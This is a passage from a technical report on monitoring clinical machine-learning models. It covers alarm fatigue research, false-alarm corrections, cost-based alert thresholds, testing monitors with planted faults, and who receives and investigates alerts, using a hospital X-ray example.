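Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after many false or useless ones. Most of the research comes from hospital wards. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 77 intensive care beds for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day (apparently counting only occupied beds). Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of 168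 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The researchers didn't measure how nurses reacted to the alarms, but they mention a patient's death after repeated low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing.

The best numbers on how people react to alerts come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower. It was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same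 year. The number of visits made no difference. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time, although it would have if clinicians simply got used to them. Low acceptance may also be partly a cause of the repeats, because a clinician who ignores a reminder is likely to see it again.

Epic, an American health records software company, sells an AI model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't only 63% of the time. MedCity News (2021) reports that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of patients and brought little benefit beyond usual care. Epic had reported much better results using a different definition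 of sepsis, based on billing codes. The researchers thought that definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The second version is better, but its alerts are still mostly false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, where the model ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The health system with the best ranking (92%) had a precision of 20%, while one with a ranking of 85% had a precision of 26%, because sepsis was rarer at the first (1.8% of visits, compared with 6.4%). These figures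 don't measure how often staff ignored the alerts.

Recent hospital studies mostly agree that too many alerts do harm, but not on how much. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month were not significantly more fatigued than those who worked fewer, though so small a sample could easily miss a moderate difference. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that nobody has established the size of the link between alarm load and fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue. Asking people about their fatigue can mislead, since some of the staff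 interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they no longer relied on them.

Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who receive machine-learning alerts. One said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one critical alert in years. Some teams silenced alerts. Experienced engineers, however, preferred to look through them because even false alerts gave them some idea of the system's health.

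*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that sent an alert when the share of filled-in values for a model input dropped by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better precision by adjusting thresholds by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. About a third answered an open question about monitoring challenges, and their complaints included false alarms and difficulty setting thresholds. None of this work measures how much less carefully engineers investigate as false alarms increase.

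People probably stop responding to weekly model alerts that rarely require action, as they do with bedside alarms, and repeated alerts probably make this worse. The figures for bedside alarms don't apply to model alerts, though, because the hospital's investigators would get only 2.6 alerts a week even at the 5% threshold, while a nurse hears 187 a day from one bed. Investigators don't have to react within seconds, but each false alarm takes them hours of work, whereas a nurse can check one with a glance at the patient. Investigators may also have to wait weeks for labels before they know whether an alert was real. If they are short of time, they may close it as false without checking properly, and the recorded alert precision will then be too low.

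### Correcting for many checks

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5%, the hospital would set the false alarm rate for each of its 48 weekly checks to 0.05/48, or about 0.1%. The 5% limit holds however the statistics are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each check. Correlation only makes the correction stricter than necessary. If the four statistics in each group always moved together, the hospital would in effect have 12 checks and could set the rate for each to 0.4%.

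The correction greatly delays detection. The clinic's flags would have to fall by 20 to trigger an alert. That would take about 11 weeks on average after the scanner change, and the model would miss nearly 150 extra patients in that time. Applying the same 5% limit to a whole year of checks would require a fall of 26 flags, and detection would take about six years.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of alerts that are false, where a week without alerts counts as zero. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For each check, the team calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

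p-value at rank k ≤ k × q / m

It then sends alerts for the k smallest, which keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. With 48 checks and q = 10%, the first four limits are 0.21%, 0.42%, 0.63% and 0.83%. If the four smallest p-values are 0.05%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9%, and no larger p-value is within its limit, the team sends three alerts. With Bonferroni at 10%, the team would send only one.

*KAISEN* uses this procedure to compare 15 traits across 16 simulated diseases. The procedure suits a one-off audit like that, where many of the gaps are probably real. In weekly monitoring, most weeks have no new fault, and the procedure can send a false alert in up to 10% of those weeks. Suppose the ten faults fall in separate weeks and the team repairs each one immediately. The other 42 weeks would then produce about four false alerts. If the procedure also catches six faults, about 40% of the year's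 alerts are false, even though the false discovery rate in each week is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds for independent statistics and for many kinds that rise and fall together. It can fail if some tend to move in opposite directions, as when the team compares each group with the rest of the network and one group's bad week makes the others look better. A version that keeps the guarantee under any correlation divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48, or about 4.5, so it misses more faults.

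Even when the guarantee holds, correlated statistics make it less useful. False alarms arrive in batches, with none for months and then several in one week. A single fault can also count as several correct alerts. If the scanner change moves all four of the clinic's statistics, those four alerts raise the limit for the next p-value to 1.04%, which makes a false alarm about another group more likely.

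Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but a monitor's checks arrive over time. Online versions set each limit using only what has happened so far. A simple one, LOND, divides q among all the planned checks and loosens the limits after each alert:

limit = the check's share of q × (1 + number of alerts so far)

If the hospital spreads q = 10% evenly over 2,496 checks, the first limit is 0.004%, the same as a Bonferroni correction for the whole year. After nine alerts, the limit is 0.04%. If the p-values are independent, these limits keep the false discovery rate at or below 10% throughout the year. But faults are rare, so the limits stay strict for a long time. The clinic's flags would take about three years on average to cross the first limit and 28 weeks to cross the limit after nine alerts. An unrepaired fault also breaks the independence assumption if the checks share data,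 and its repeated weekly alerts loosen the limits for every other group.

Correcting for many tests delays alerts less when evidence accumulates from week to week. Dai and colleagues gave each group its own anytime-valid test and divided the error limit among the groups. In their vaccine data, with 29 groups, this delayed the first alert only slightly. The e-detector also accumulates evidence. With a limit of 175 on one chart, it took about 16 weeks to detect a fall in sensitivity to 80%. To keep an average of at least 175 weeks between false alarms across 48 charts, the hospital would multiply the limit by 48, to 8,400. The delay depends on the logarithm of the limit, so it would rise only to about 27 weeks. The weekly Bonferroni correction, by contrast, increased the clinic's delay from 1.6 weeks to 11.

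### Deriving a threshold from costs

None of these corrections takes account of what a false alarm or a late alert costs. A team can include both by choosing the threshold with the lowest yearly cost:

yearly cost = c × F + r × h × D

Here c is the cost of an investigation, F the number of false alarms a year, r the number of faults a year, h the harm per week of an undetected fault, and D the expected delay in weeks. The formula leaves out the cost of investigating real faults, which is the same at every threshold if the monitor eventually detects them all.

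Suppose an investigation takes 10 hours of staff time, and the hospital would spend 5 hours to prevent one missed patient. The scanner fault causes 12.8 extra misses a week, so h is 64 hours. The table gives the yearly loss for the clinic's chart of weekly flags.

| Alert when flags fall by | False alarms a year | Weeks to an alert | Cost with a fault every 2 years | Cost with a fault every 10 years |
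|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 3.9 | 1.2 | 79 hours | 47 hours |
| 12 or more | 1.2 | 1.6 | 64 hours | 23 hours |
| 15 or more | 0.3 | 2.6 | 88 hours | 20 hours |
| 18 or more | 0.05 | 5.7 | 182 hours | 37 hours |

Of the four limits, 12 is best if faults are fairly common and 15 is best if they are rare. A higher limit is worthwhile if the investigation time it saves outweighs the harm from the extra delay. Moving from 12 to 15 saves about nine hours of investigation a year but adds about 65 hours of harm per fault, so it is worthwhile only if such faults occur less than once every seven years.

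The value of preventing a missed patient is the hardest number to set, but any choice of threshold implies one. With a fault every two years, choosing a threshold of 18 instead of 15 saves 2.4 hours of staff time a year and leads to about 19 more missed patients a year. The hospital would in effect be valuing the prevention of each miss at less than eight minutes of staff time.

The calculation also assumes that someone properly investigates every alert. If investigators dismiss half of them unread, the real delay is longer than the table shows, and a limit that appears to add little delay may add a substantial amount.

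### From staff hours to an alert budget

If the hospital used the limit of 12 flags, or its equivalent, on all 48 charts, it would get about 58 false alarms a year, which would take 580 hours to investigate. If it has only 260 hours a year, or five a week, it can carry out 26 investigations. If seven of those concern real faults, 19 remain for false alarms. Dividing 19 by the 2,496 checks made each year gives a false-alarm chance of 0.76% per check, which corresponds to a limit of about 2.7 standard errors. Alert precision would be 7 out of 26, or 27%.

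The hospital should compare this result with the limit from the cost calculation. If limited staff time requires a much higher limit, the hospital can see how much harm the shortage causes and may decide to find more hours.

Alerts that average one every two weeks can still arrive in clusters. When COVID-19 reached the United States, the number of alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A change of that size could use up a year's budget in a few weeks, just when a model is most likely to fail. The team needs to keep some hours in reserve and have a rule for which alerts to investigate first.

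That rule can easily work against small groups. Suppose the team ranks alerts by how many standard errors each statistic has moved. A rise in the network's flag rate from 10% to 11% is 4.7 standard errors, while the clinic's fall from 40 flags to 27 is 2.2. The team would investigate the network's 200 extra flags, which may be harmless, before a fault that makes the model miss half of the disease at the clinic. Ranking by the number of patients affected would also favour large groups.

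A single limit for all groups has a similar effect. With a limit of 2.7 standard errors, the clinic's fault would take three to four weeks to trigger an alert. The same fault at a site with 4,000 scans a week would move its flags by nearly seven standard errors and trigger an alert almost immediately. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests based on incident reports, where the larger of two equally harmed groups is detected first. The hospital's monitoring would even appear to improve if it stopped tracking its smallest groups, because it would have fewer false alarms and probably higher alert precision.

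The hospital could reserve some investigations for small groups, perhaps six of the 26, and give those groups looser limits. It should also report each group's expected detection delay next to its alert count. For groups with too few cases to test at all, *KAISEN* flags the lack of data, which at least prevents anyone from mistaking an absence of alerts for good performance.

### Sending fewer alerts for the same faults

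Grouping related alerts is the most obvious way to reduce their number, because one fault often changes many statistics. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a company with more than 200 cloud systems, most of which sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Its engineers had written overlapping rules that produced duplicate alerts with only minor differences. At Meta, Shankar and colleagues grouped correlated model inputs and monitored each group as a whole. In a case study on Instagram's data, their method averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier method.

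But averaging over a group of inputs can hide a fault in one of them. Shankar and colleagues note that a bug typically breaks a single input, and if one of ten inputs breaks, the group's average moves only a tenth as far as that input. Grouping alerts by time and place can also combine unrelated problems. If the clinic's new scanner and a separate labelling error both appear in the same week, an investigator may find the scanner, close the whole group and miss the labelling error.

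Severity tiers separate alerts that need attention the same day from those that can wait for a weekly review. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that tiers have proved feasible in single-site studies of medication alerts. Tiers can fail if nobody reads the lower one, where small groups will end up if severity depends on the number of patients. They can also fail if staff keep moving alerts to a higher tier. The hospital that Drew and colleagues studied had switched five heart-rhythm alarms from silent text messages, the manufacturer's setting, to audible alarms. The one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days, became a major source of excessive alarms.

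A team can also require persistence, so that a statistic must cross its limit two weeks in a row to trigger an alert. At the clinic, two consecutive falls of at least 12 flags would occur by chance about once in 36 years, and after the scanner change the alert would come in 4.3 weeks on average. This rule would give fewer false alerts than a single fall of 18 and detect the change sooner. However, a fault lasting only one week would never trigger an alert. Persistence also adds little protection against false alerts if the windows overlap, because two successive four-week averages share three-quarters of their data.

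A monitor can suppress repeat alerts for a set time after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that suppressing repeats for eight hours after each sepsis alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although precision would remain low. A weekly monitor might suppress repeats until the team closes the investigation. The fault could get worse during that time, or a second one could begin, so the monitor should send a new alert if the statistic moves much further from normal. Suppression should also end by a set date, even if the investigation is still open.

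One company in Shankar and Garcia's interviews was working on a model to decide whether to show an alert based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. If engineers ignored a type of alert because they were overworked, the model could learn to hide it, and they would have no further chance to find out that it mattered.

Checking a random sample of suppressed alerts would guard against this, just as the audit guards against missed disease. The hospital's budget excludes about 107 of the 133 alerts that the 5% threshold would produce each year. Investigating a random one in twenty of them would take about 50 hours and give the hospital some idea of how many real faults it is ignoring.

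## Testing the monitor on past data and planted faults

Calculations of false-alarm rates and detection delays assume that weeks are independent and that the hospital knows the normal rate. These assumptions rarely hold for real data, so the hospital should run the monitor on past data before anyone depends on it. It can replay a quiet period to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, then plant faults in the same data to see which ones the monitor catches.

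### Replaying a quiet period

The team picks a past period when, as far as anyone knows, the model worked normally, and feeds the data from that period to the monitor one week at a time. At each step, the monitor may use only what the hospital knew on that date. If a radiologist corrected a March label in May, the replay of March has to use the original label. Otherwise, the monitor will seem to detect problems sooner than it could have.

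Someone should look into each alert in the replay before counting it as false, because the period may contain a fault that nobody noticed. If so, the baseline is wrong as well.

A year of weekly data gives only a rough estimate of how often a chart gives false alarms. With a limit of 12 flags below normal, the clinic's chart gives one about every 43 weeks, but it has a 29% chance of giving none in a year. A year with no false alarms is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 18 weeks. The team can learn more by pooling the charts of similar-sized groups, or by building extra years from randomly chosen past weeks. It should draw blocks of consecutive weeks, because drawing single weeks breaks up any runs of bad weeks.

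### Planting faults

The team can imitate the scanner fault by marking a random 44% of the clinic's true flags as unflagged, which lowers sensitivity from 90% to 50%. Each altered scan becomes a miss with a known label, and the replayed audit has a 1 in 36 chance of picking it.

This method tests only statistics based on counts. To test statistics based on scores, the team can alter the images and rerun the model on them. That takes more work, but the team doesn't have to guess how the scores would change.

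The planted faults should vary in size, speed and the group they affect. Feng and colleagues simulated faults that affected all patients, a known subgroup, or a subgroup that the monitor had defined wrongly. The ranking of the checks on predictive values depended on how widespread the fault was and whether it stayed within a known subgroup. A team that plants faults only in the groups it already tracks may therefore choose a monitor that does badly on faults in other groups.

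The team should plant harmless changes too, since only some shifts make a model worse, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. For example, it could replay a winter with many more elderly patients and count any drift alerts as false alarms. It should also leave out runs in which the monitor is already alerting when the planted fault begins, because the earlier alert would look like an immediate detection.

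The table shows what such a test might find for the clinic's weekly flags. The figures are illustrative and come from a calculation, not a real replay. Each percentage is the share of planted faults caught within eight weeks. The number after it is the average delay before the alert if the team lets the fault run until then.

| Alert when flags fall by | False alarms in two quiet years | Sudden fall to 50% sensitivity | Same fall spread over ten weeks | Sudden fall to 70% sensitivity |
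|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 2.4 | over 99%, 1.6 weeks | 82%, 6.1 weeks | 80%, 5.6 weeks |
| 15 or more | 0.6 | 98%, 2.6 weeks | 49%, 8.5 weeks | 43%, 15 weeks |
| 18 or more | 0.1 | 79%, 5.7 weeks | 19%, 12.6 weeks | 14%, 54 weeks |

With a limit of 15, the monitor misses more than half of the slower or smaller faults in the first eight weeks. If the team planted only the sudden, severe fault, limits of 12 and 15 would look almost equally good. Results like these would be a reason to try a CUSUM chart as well, since it adds up small falls.

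Before seeing any results, the team should write down how many false alarms it can handle and the smallest fault it needs to catch. It can then choose the limit on one period and check it on a later one, as Naveed and colleagues recommend, because a limit chosen to perform well on one set of data usually performs slightly worse on new data. The team should fix the limit before the monitor goes live and change it only for a stated reason. Otherwise, it will be tempted to raise the limit a little after each annoying false alarm.

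### Planted faults in simulated patients

*KAISEN* (July 2026) tested a CUSUM chart in this way on synthetic patient data. The chart tracked the equalized-odds difference between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes. The study simulated 16 diseases in each of three randomly generated cohorts, for 48 runs in total. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows set the baseline, and the next twelve had no planted fault. The study then began lowering the scores of correctly flagged patients in the Medicaid and uninsured group.

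| Alarm limit, in baseline standard deviations | Shifts caught, of 48 | Mean delay when caught | False alarms | Quiet windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 (reference) | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 removed four-fifths of the false alarms and missed only three more shifts. No single cohort showed this overall trade-off, because one cohort produced all the false alarms at the reference limit and another had seven shifts that went undetected at every limit. Results varied much less by which disease the model predicted.

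*KAISEN* traces the misses partly to its rule for setting the limit. The limit was a multiple of the baseline's standard deviation, so the noisiest cohort got the highest limit, even though its shifts were the hardest to see. It concludes that a limit tuned on one cohort doesn't transfer to another, and advises setting the limit on quiet data from the population where the model will run.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study recalculated the limit for each run instead of tuning it on one cohort and using it on another. It also included only three cohorts, too few to show how often a limit set on one cohort would fail on another.

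The short baseline may explain part of the problem. The gap between groups had a standard deviation of about 0.05 from window to window, so an average over eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018. The chart's allowance was only 0.005, so if the baseline estimate is one standard error too low, the running score climbs by about 0.013 a window even when nothing is wrong. The 27 false alarms also came from five runs, so many were probably repeats of an earlier alarm in the same run. A longer baseline and a rule for suppressing repeats might have considerably improved the monitor's results.

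With synthetic data, researchers know exactly when the fault began. But they also wrote the program that generated the patients, and real hospitals have missing records, late labels and several changes at once. *KAISEN* says that its results describe the procedure and establish nothing about clinical validity. Failure in a test on synthetic data is more informative than success, because a monitor that misses faults in tidy data is unlikely to do better in a hospital.

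Planting shifts in real records brings a test closer to practice. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, drew 200 batches of 1,000 images from a collection of mammograms. After the first 100 batches, they included many more images from a group on which their model did poorly. A CUSUM chart of sensitivity detected the change after one batch when the group was Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and after two when it was patients aged 80 or over. It gave one false alarm in the first test and four in the second.

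These delays are probably shorter than they would be in ordinary use. The added group's share rose by 30 percentage points in a single step, although the two groups normally supply under 1% and about 5% of the images. Kundu and colleagues also tuned the chart's allowance, apparently on the same simulated batches they used to measure the chart's performance.

### A diagnostic that failed without any sign

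*KAISEN* also tested a tool for explaining why a gap between groups exists. The tool replaces certain inputs for the disadvantaged group, such as stand-ins for poverty, with values typical of the comparison group. If the predictions change a lot, the tool attributes the gap to the model's reliance on those inputs. If the predictions hardly change but differ from the labels unusually often, it attributes the gap to the labels.

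The tool gave the right answer in all 144 cases when the researchers specified which inputs to replace. When they gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it got none right. In 36 cases it reported no material disparity. In the other 12 it identified the labels as the cause, which would have led investigators to look in the wrong place. Nothing in its output distinguished these reports from correct ones.

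When the researchers planted both causes together, the tool attributed the problem to the model in 21 runs and to the labels in 27, because it could report only one cause. *KAISEN* recommends choosing the inputs in advance and printing them beside the result, just as it recommends printing the minimum detectable difference beside each gap. A reader could then see that the tool had examined the wrong inputs. A monitor's weekly report should likewise list the sites, groups and statistics it checked.

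### What evaluations of real monitors have measured

In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found 78 that present an approach or tool, and 45 of these report no formal evaluation. The counts differ considerably between academic publications and grey literature, which here includes company websites and preprints.

| Evaluation | Academic | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
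| None reported | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline data or user study | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A third of the academic sources tested a monitor in live production, compared with one of the 54 grey sources. The shortage of evidence therefore comes largely from product descriptions. A tool may work well even if its maker's website doesn't report a test, but a buyer can't tell. The review didn't grade its sources' quality or check their results, so even the nine live evaluations may vary a good deal in strength.

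Across the evaluations, researchers mostly measured predictive accuracy, running speed and data quality. They rarely measured whether a monitor helped the people using it or improved the organisation's results. Naveed and colleagues also separate direct evidence, such as the share of faults detected, from indirect evidence, such as a model improving after someone acted on an alert. Something else might have caused the improvement.

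One of the live evaluations, *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), describes a monitor that LinkedIn had run on most of its production models for over a year, but its accuracy figures come from replaying recorded data from more than 1,000 models. The monitor caught all 18 known problems in those data with a precision of 47%, or about 20 false alerts. Filtering out brief, mild or low-traffic anomalies raised precision to 50%, but the monitor then missed one problem.

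The perfect detection rate is less impressive because it covers only the 18 problems that model owners had recognised or acted on, and leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. The same doubt applies to Uber's report that its data-quality platform detected around 90% of incidents across more than 2,000 datasets. Planted faults avoid this difficulty because the team knows how many there are.

Xu and colleagues also planted anomalies, adding sudden spikes and lasting shifts to 863 artificial series. Detection was worse in noisier series and better for larger anomalies. How long an anomaly lasted made little difference, probably because the monitor either caught it in the first few days or not at all.

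### When to test again

A test result applies only to the conditions under which the team ran the test. Naveed and colleagues advise reviewing the baselines, thresholds and alerts after any update to the model, data pipeline, prompts, tools or policies. They also recommend testing monitors on past incidents. After a real scanner fault, the hospital should keep the data from the affected weeks and include it in every later test.

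Suppose a new version of the X-ray model flags 9% of scans instead of 10%. The clinic's normal count falls from 40 to 36. If the alert still goes off at 28 flags or fewer, it would give a false alarm every 11 weeks instead of every 43. The hospital can avoid this by running the new version on last year's stored images before release and using the resulting year of normal counts to reset the alert.

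A new population can cause the same problem. If the clinic takes over a neighbouring practice and its volume doubles to 800 scans a week, the weekly number of flags will vary more by chance. A fall of 12 from the new average of 80 would occur about once every 12 weeks. No past data exist for the merged clinic, so the team could use a provisional limit and audit more scans until it has enough quiet weeks to test the limit on.

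Changes in how people label scans are easier to overlook, because the model and the patients stay the same. Suppose two radiologists start reading each audited scan instead of one, and together they find 5.7 misses a week instead of 4.4. The model is no worse, but an alert set at 11 misses would now give about five times as many false alarms, just as it would in a winter with more disease. The two radiologists can re-read a sample of older audited scans to set a new baseline.

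### Telling a silent monitor from a healthy system

A monitor that has stopped receiving data sends no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong. The simplest remedy is to have the monitor send a short message every week, even when there is no alert, with the number of scans and labels it received and the date of the newest. A separate program should raise an alert if the message doesn't arrive.

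The team also needs to compare the monitor's counts for each site with an independent source, such as the hospital's image archive. If the clinic's feed breaks, the clinic's count drops from 400 to zero, but the network's total drops by only 2%, which a public holiday could explain.

Some broken feeds still deliver the expected number of records. If a program keeps resending an old file, the clinic's flag count will be the same every week. Three identical counts in a row would happen by chance only about 1 time in 400. If the audit findings stop arriving and the software treats each missing label as "no disease", the audit will report no misses and the model will appear perfect. In a normal week the audit has a 1.2% chance of finding no misses, and the chance of this happening two weeks in a row is about 1 in 6,600. The hospital should investigate results that are too good as well as those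 that are too bad.

LinkedIn's monitor tracks the daily number of requests to each model and the share of input values that are missing or set to a default. Xu and colleagues describe two faults from its use, both involving such values. In one, an interface redesign changed the format of the tracking data, and some members' inputs went missing. In the other, default values made several important inputs identical for every member. But when Xu and colleagues measured the monitor's accuracy, they skipped detection whenever the preceding two to four weeks contained a missing value, so their figures don't measure how well it works when a feed breaks.

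None of these checks proves that an alert would reach anyone. To test this, the team can regularly send a small batch of marked test records through a copy of the whole pipeline. The batch should contain a fault large enough that the monitor should always catch it, and the records must stay out of the real statistics and off the radiologists' reading lists. If the test alert doesn't arrive, the team should treat every week without alerts since the last successful test as unchecked.

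## Sending an alert to the right people and investigating it

A test alert shows that messages arrive, but a real alert helps patients only if someone has agreed to act on it. Many organisations haven't decided who that is. Rao and colleagues held three workshops on monitoring for NIST in 2025, and their March 2026 report quotes one participant as saying it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". That is one anonymous remark, but interviews in health care support it. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most of the institutions studied had only ad hoc monitoring. A medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the first rule was to check once a year.

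*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more definite arrangement at Stanford Health Care. Its monitoring plans specify which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do. The team admits that poorer health systems may lack the resources for this work.

### What the alert should contain

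An alert should show how large the change is and where to look first. Suppose the clinic starts using a new scanner on a Monday. The model flags 31 scans from that scanner in the first week and 27 in the second. Only the second week's count is below the lower limit of 28.

| Item | The clinic's alert |
|---|---|
| Statistic | Scans flagged in one week |
| Group | The small clinic (400 scans, 2% of the network) |
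| Size of change | 27 flags, compared with a baseline of 40 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 19 to 39 flags; chance alone causes a fall of 12 or more about once in 43 weeks |
| Likely start | Last week, when the model flagged 31 scans |
| Recent changes | New scanner model in the log since Monday of last week |
| Other groups | No similar fall at any other site |
| Sample cases | The 27 flagged scans and 20 random unflagged ones |
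| Owner and deadline | The analyst on duty, by the end of the next working day |

The start date helps the investigator match the change to an entry in the log, and it determines which patients' cases may need to be reviewed again. The last week with a score of zero on a CUSUM chart gives a rough estimate of that date. If the scores over five weeks are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the change probably began around the second week.

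The sample needs unflagged scans because the missed patients are among them. Twenty scans will contain only about one missed patient, too few to measure anything, but a radiologist may immediately notice that the images look different.

An alert can also report a change in equipment before any statistic changes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built. Its system sends an alert when a scanner model first appears in the data. At the X-ray clinic, that alert would come in the first week, regardless of the flag count.

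### Who receives it and who can pause the model

The scanner fault causes nearly two extra missed patients a day. Leaving an alert in someone's inbox for a week therefore does as much harm as detecting the fault a week later, so the alert needs a deadline and a named owner with a deputy.

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) explain how another Mayo team shared this work. Their model, Control Tower, predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. Four people took month-long turns checking its statistics every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. The person who had developed the model wasn't on the rota because their main job would be to retrain it if necessary. With several people checking, one might ignore a 5% shift that another would act on. The team emailed each other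 about every shift they noticed and decided together, but a written limit would make the decision depend less on who was on duty.

The Mayo team also agreed on four colour-coded messages for clinical staff. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant staff should use the scores with caution, for example when the scores were a day old. Red meant staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed a problem, such as an input that was missing entirely.

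Someone must have the authority to send the red message. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with temporary suspension when safety is at risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that organisations often make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's overall behaviour and people who enforce the rules. In the X-ray network, these could be the reading radiologist, the analyst who receives the alert and a safety officer. The lead radiologist could have the power to pause the model at one site, which would send that site's scans to radiologists while the model kept running elsewhere.

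The lead radiologist doesn't need proof of a fault before pausing the system. At three minutes a scan, reading the clinic's 373 unflagged scans takes about 19 hours a week. By the estimate used to choose the clinic's alert threshold, the fault does 64 hours' worth of harm a week, so a pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 30%. If 27% of alerts are real, an alert alone doesn't quite justify a pause, but a new scanner in the log raises the chance of a fault well above 30%.

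### What to check first

The investigator should start with the causes that are quickest to check and that would invalidate later checks. For example, the investigator should check for faulty labels before measuring calibration, which requires correct labels.

| Order | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data fault | Record counts, missing values, formats, model version and equipment |
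| 2 | Change in case mix | Whether the patients' ages and reasons for scanning explain the change |
| 3 | Change in labelling | Whether radiologists still give the same labels to old scans |
| 4 | Loss of calibration | Whether the scores still match the share of patients with disease |
| 5 | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Whether patients with the same inputs now have different outcomes |

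Faust and colleagues' experience supports checking the data first. They list 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023, and nearly all were technical, such as a slow database, an unannounced server restart or an expired certificate. In one case, the laboratory adopted a new code for troponin tests, which detect heart damage, and the model didn't recognise it. The number of tests therefore appeared to fall gradually, as if the patients had changed. The team fixed this without retraining the model by linking the new code to the old input. However, technical faults are probably overrepresented in the list, because the team compiled it from emails with IT staff. The team also never built the data feed it had planned for patient outcomes, so it could hardly have detected a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

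Investigators may need to compare many cases to find the data fault behind a failure. Cook and colleagues monitor an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It often failed to produce any result, so specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked unique until the team pooled them at its 2024 annual review and found that many came from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm failed on very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced. The team stopped sending it those images and began developing a new model. Blocking all scans from the new scanners would have excluded some that the algorithm could handle.

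Investigators check calibration late because several causes can damage it, so a calibration gap shows how wrong the scores are but not why. They consider a changed relation last because they can usually infer it only after ruling out the other causes.

### The clinic's alert, from start to decision

The analyst opens the alert on Monday morning. All 400 scans have arrived, each with a score from the right version of the model, so the feed is working. But the analyst finds the new scanner in the log, and the lead radiologist pauses the model for the clinic that day.

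The analyst then checks the case mix, using the model's usual flag rates of 16% for patients over 65 and 6% for younger ones. In the week of the alert, slightly fewer of the clinic's patients than usual were over 65.

| | Over 65 | Younger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a usual week | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Flags in a usual week | 25.6 | 14.4 | 40 |
| Patients in the alert week | 144 | 256 | 400 |
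| Flags expected from those patients | 23.0 | 15.4 | 38.4 |
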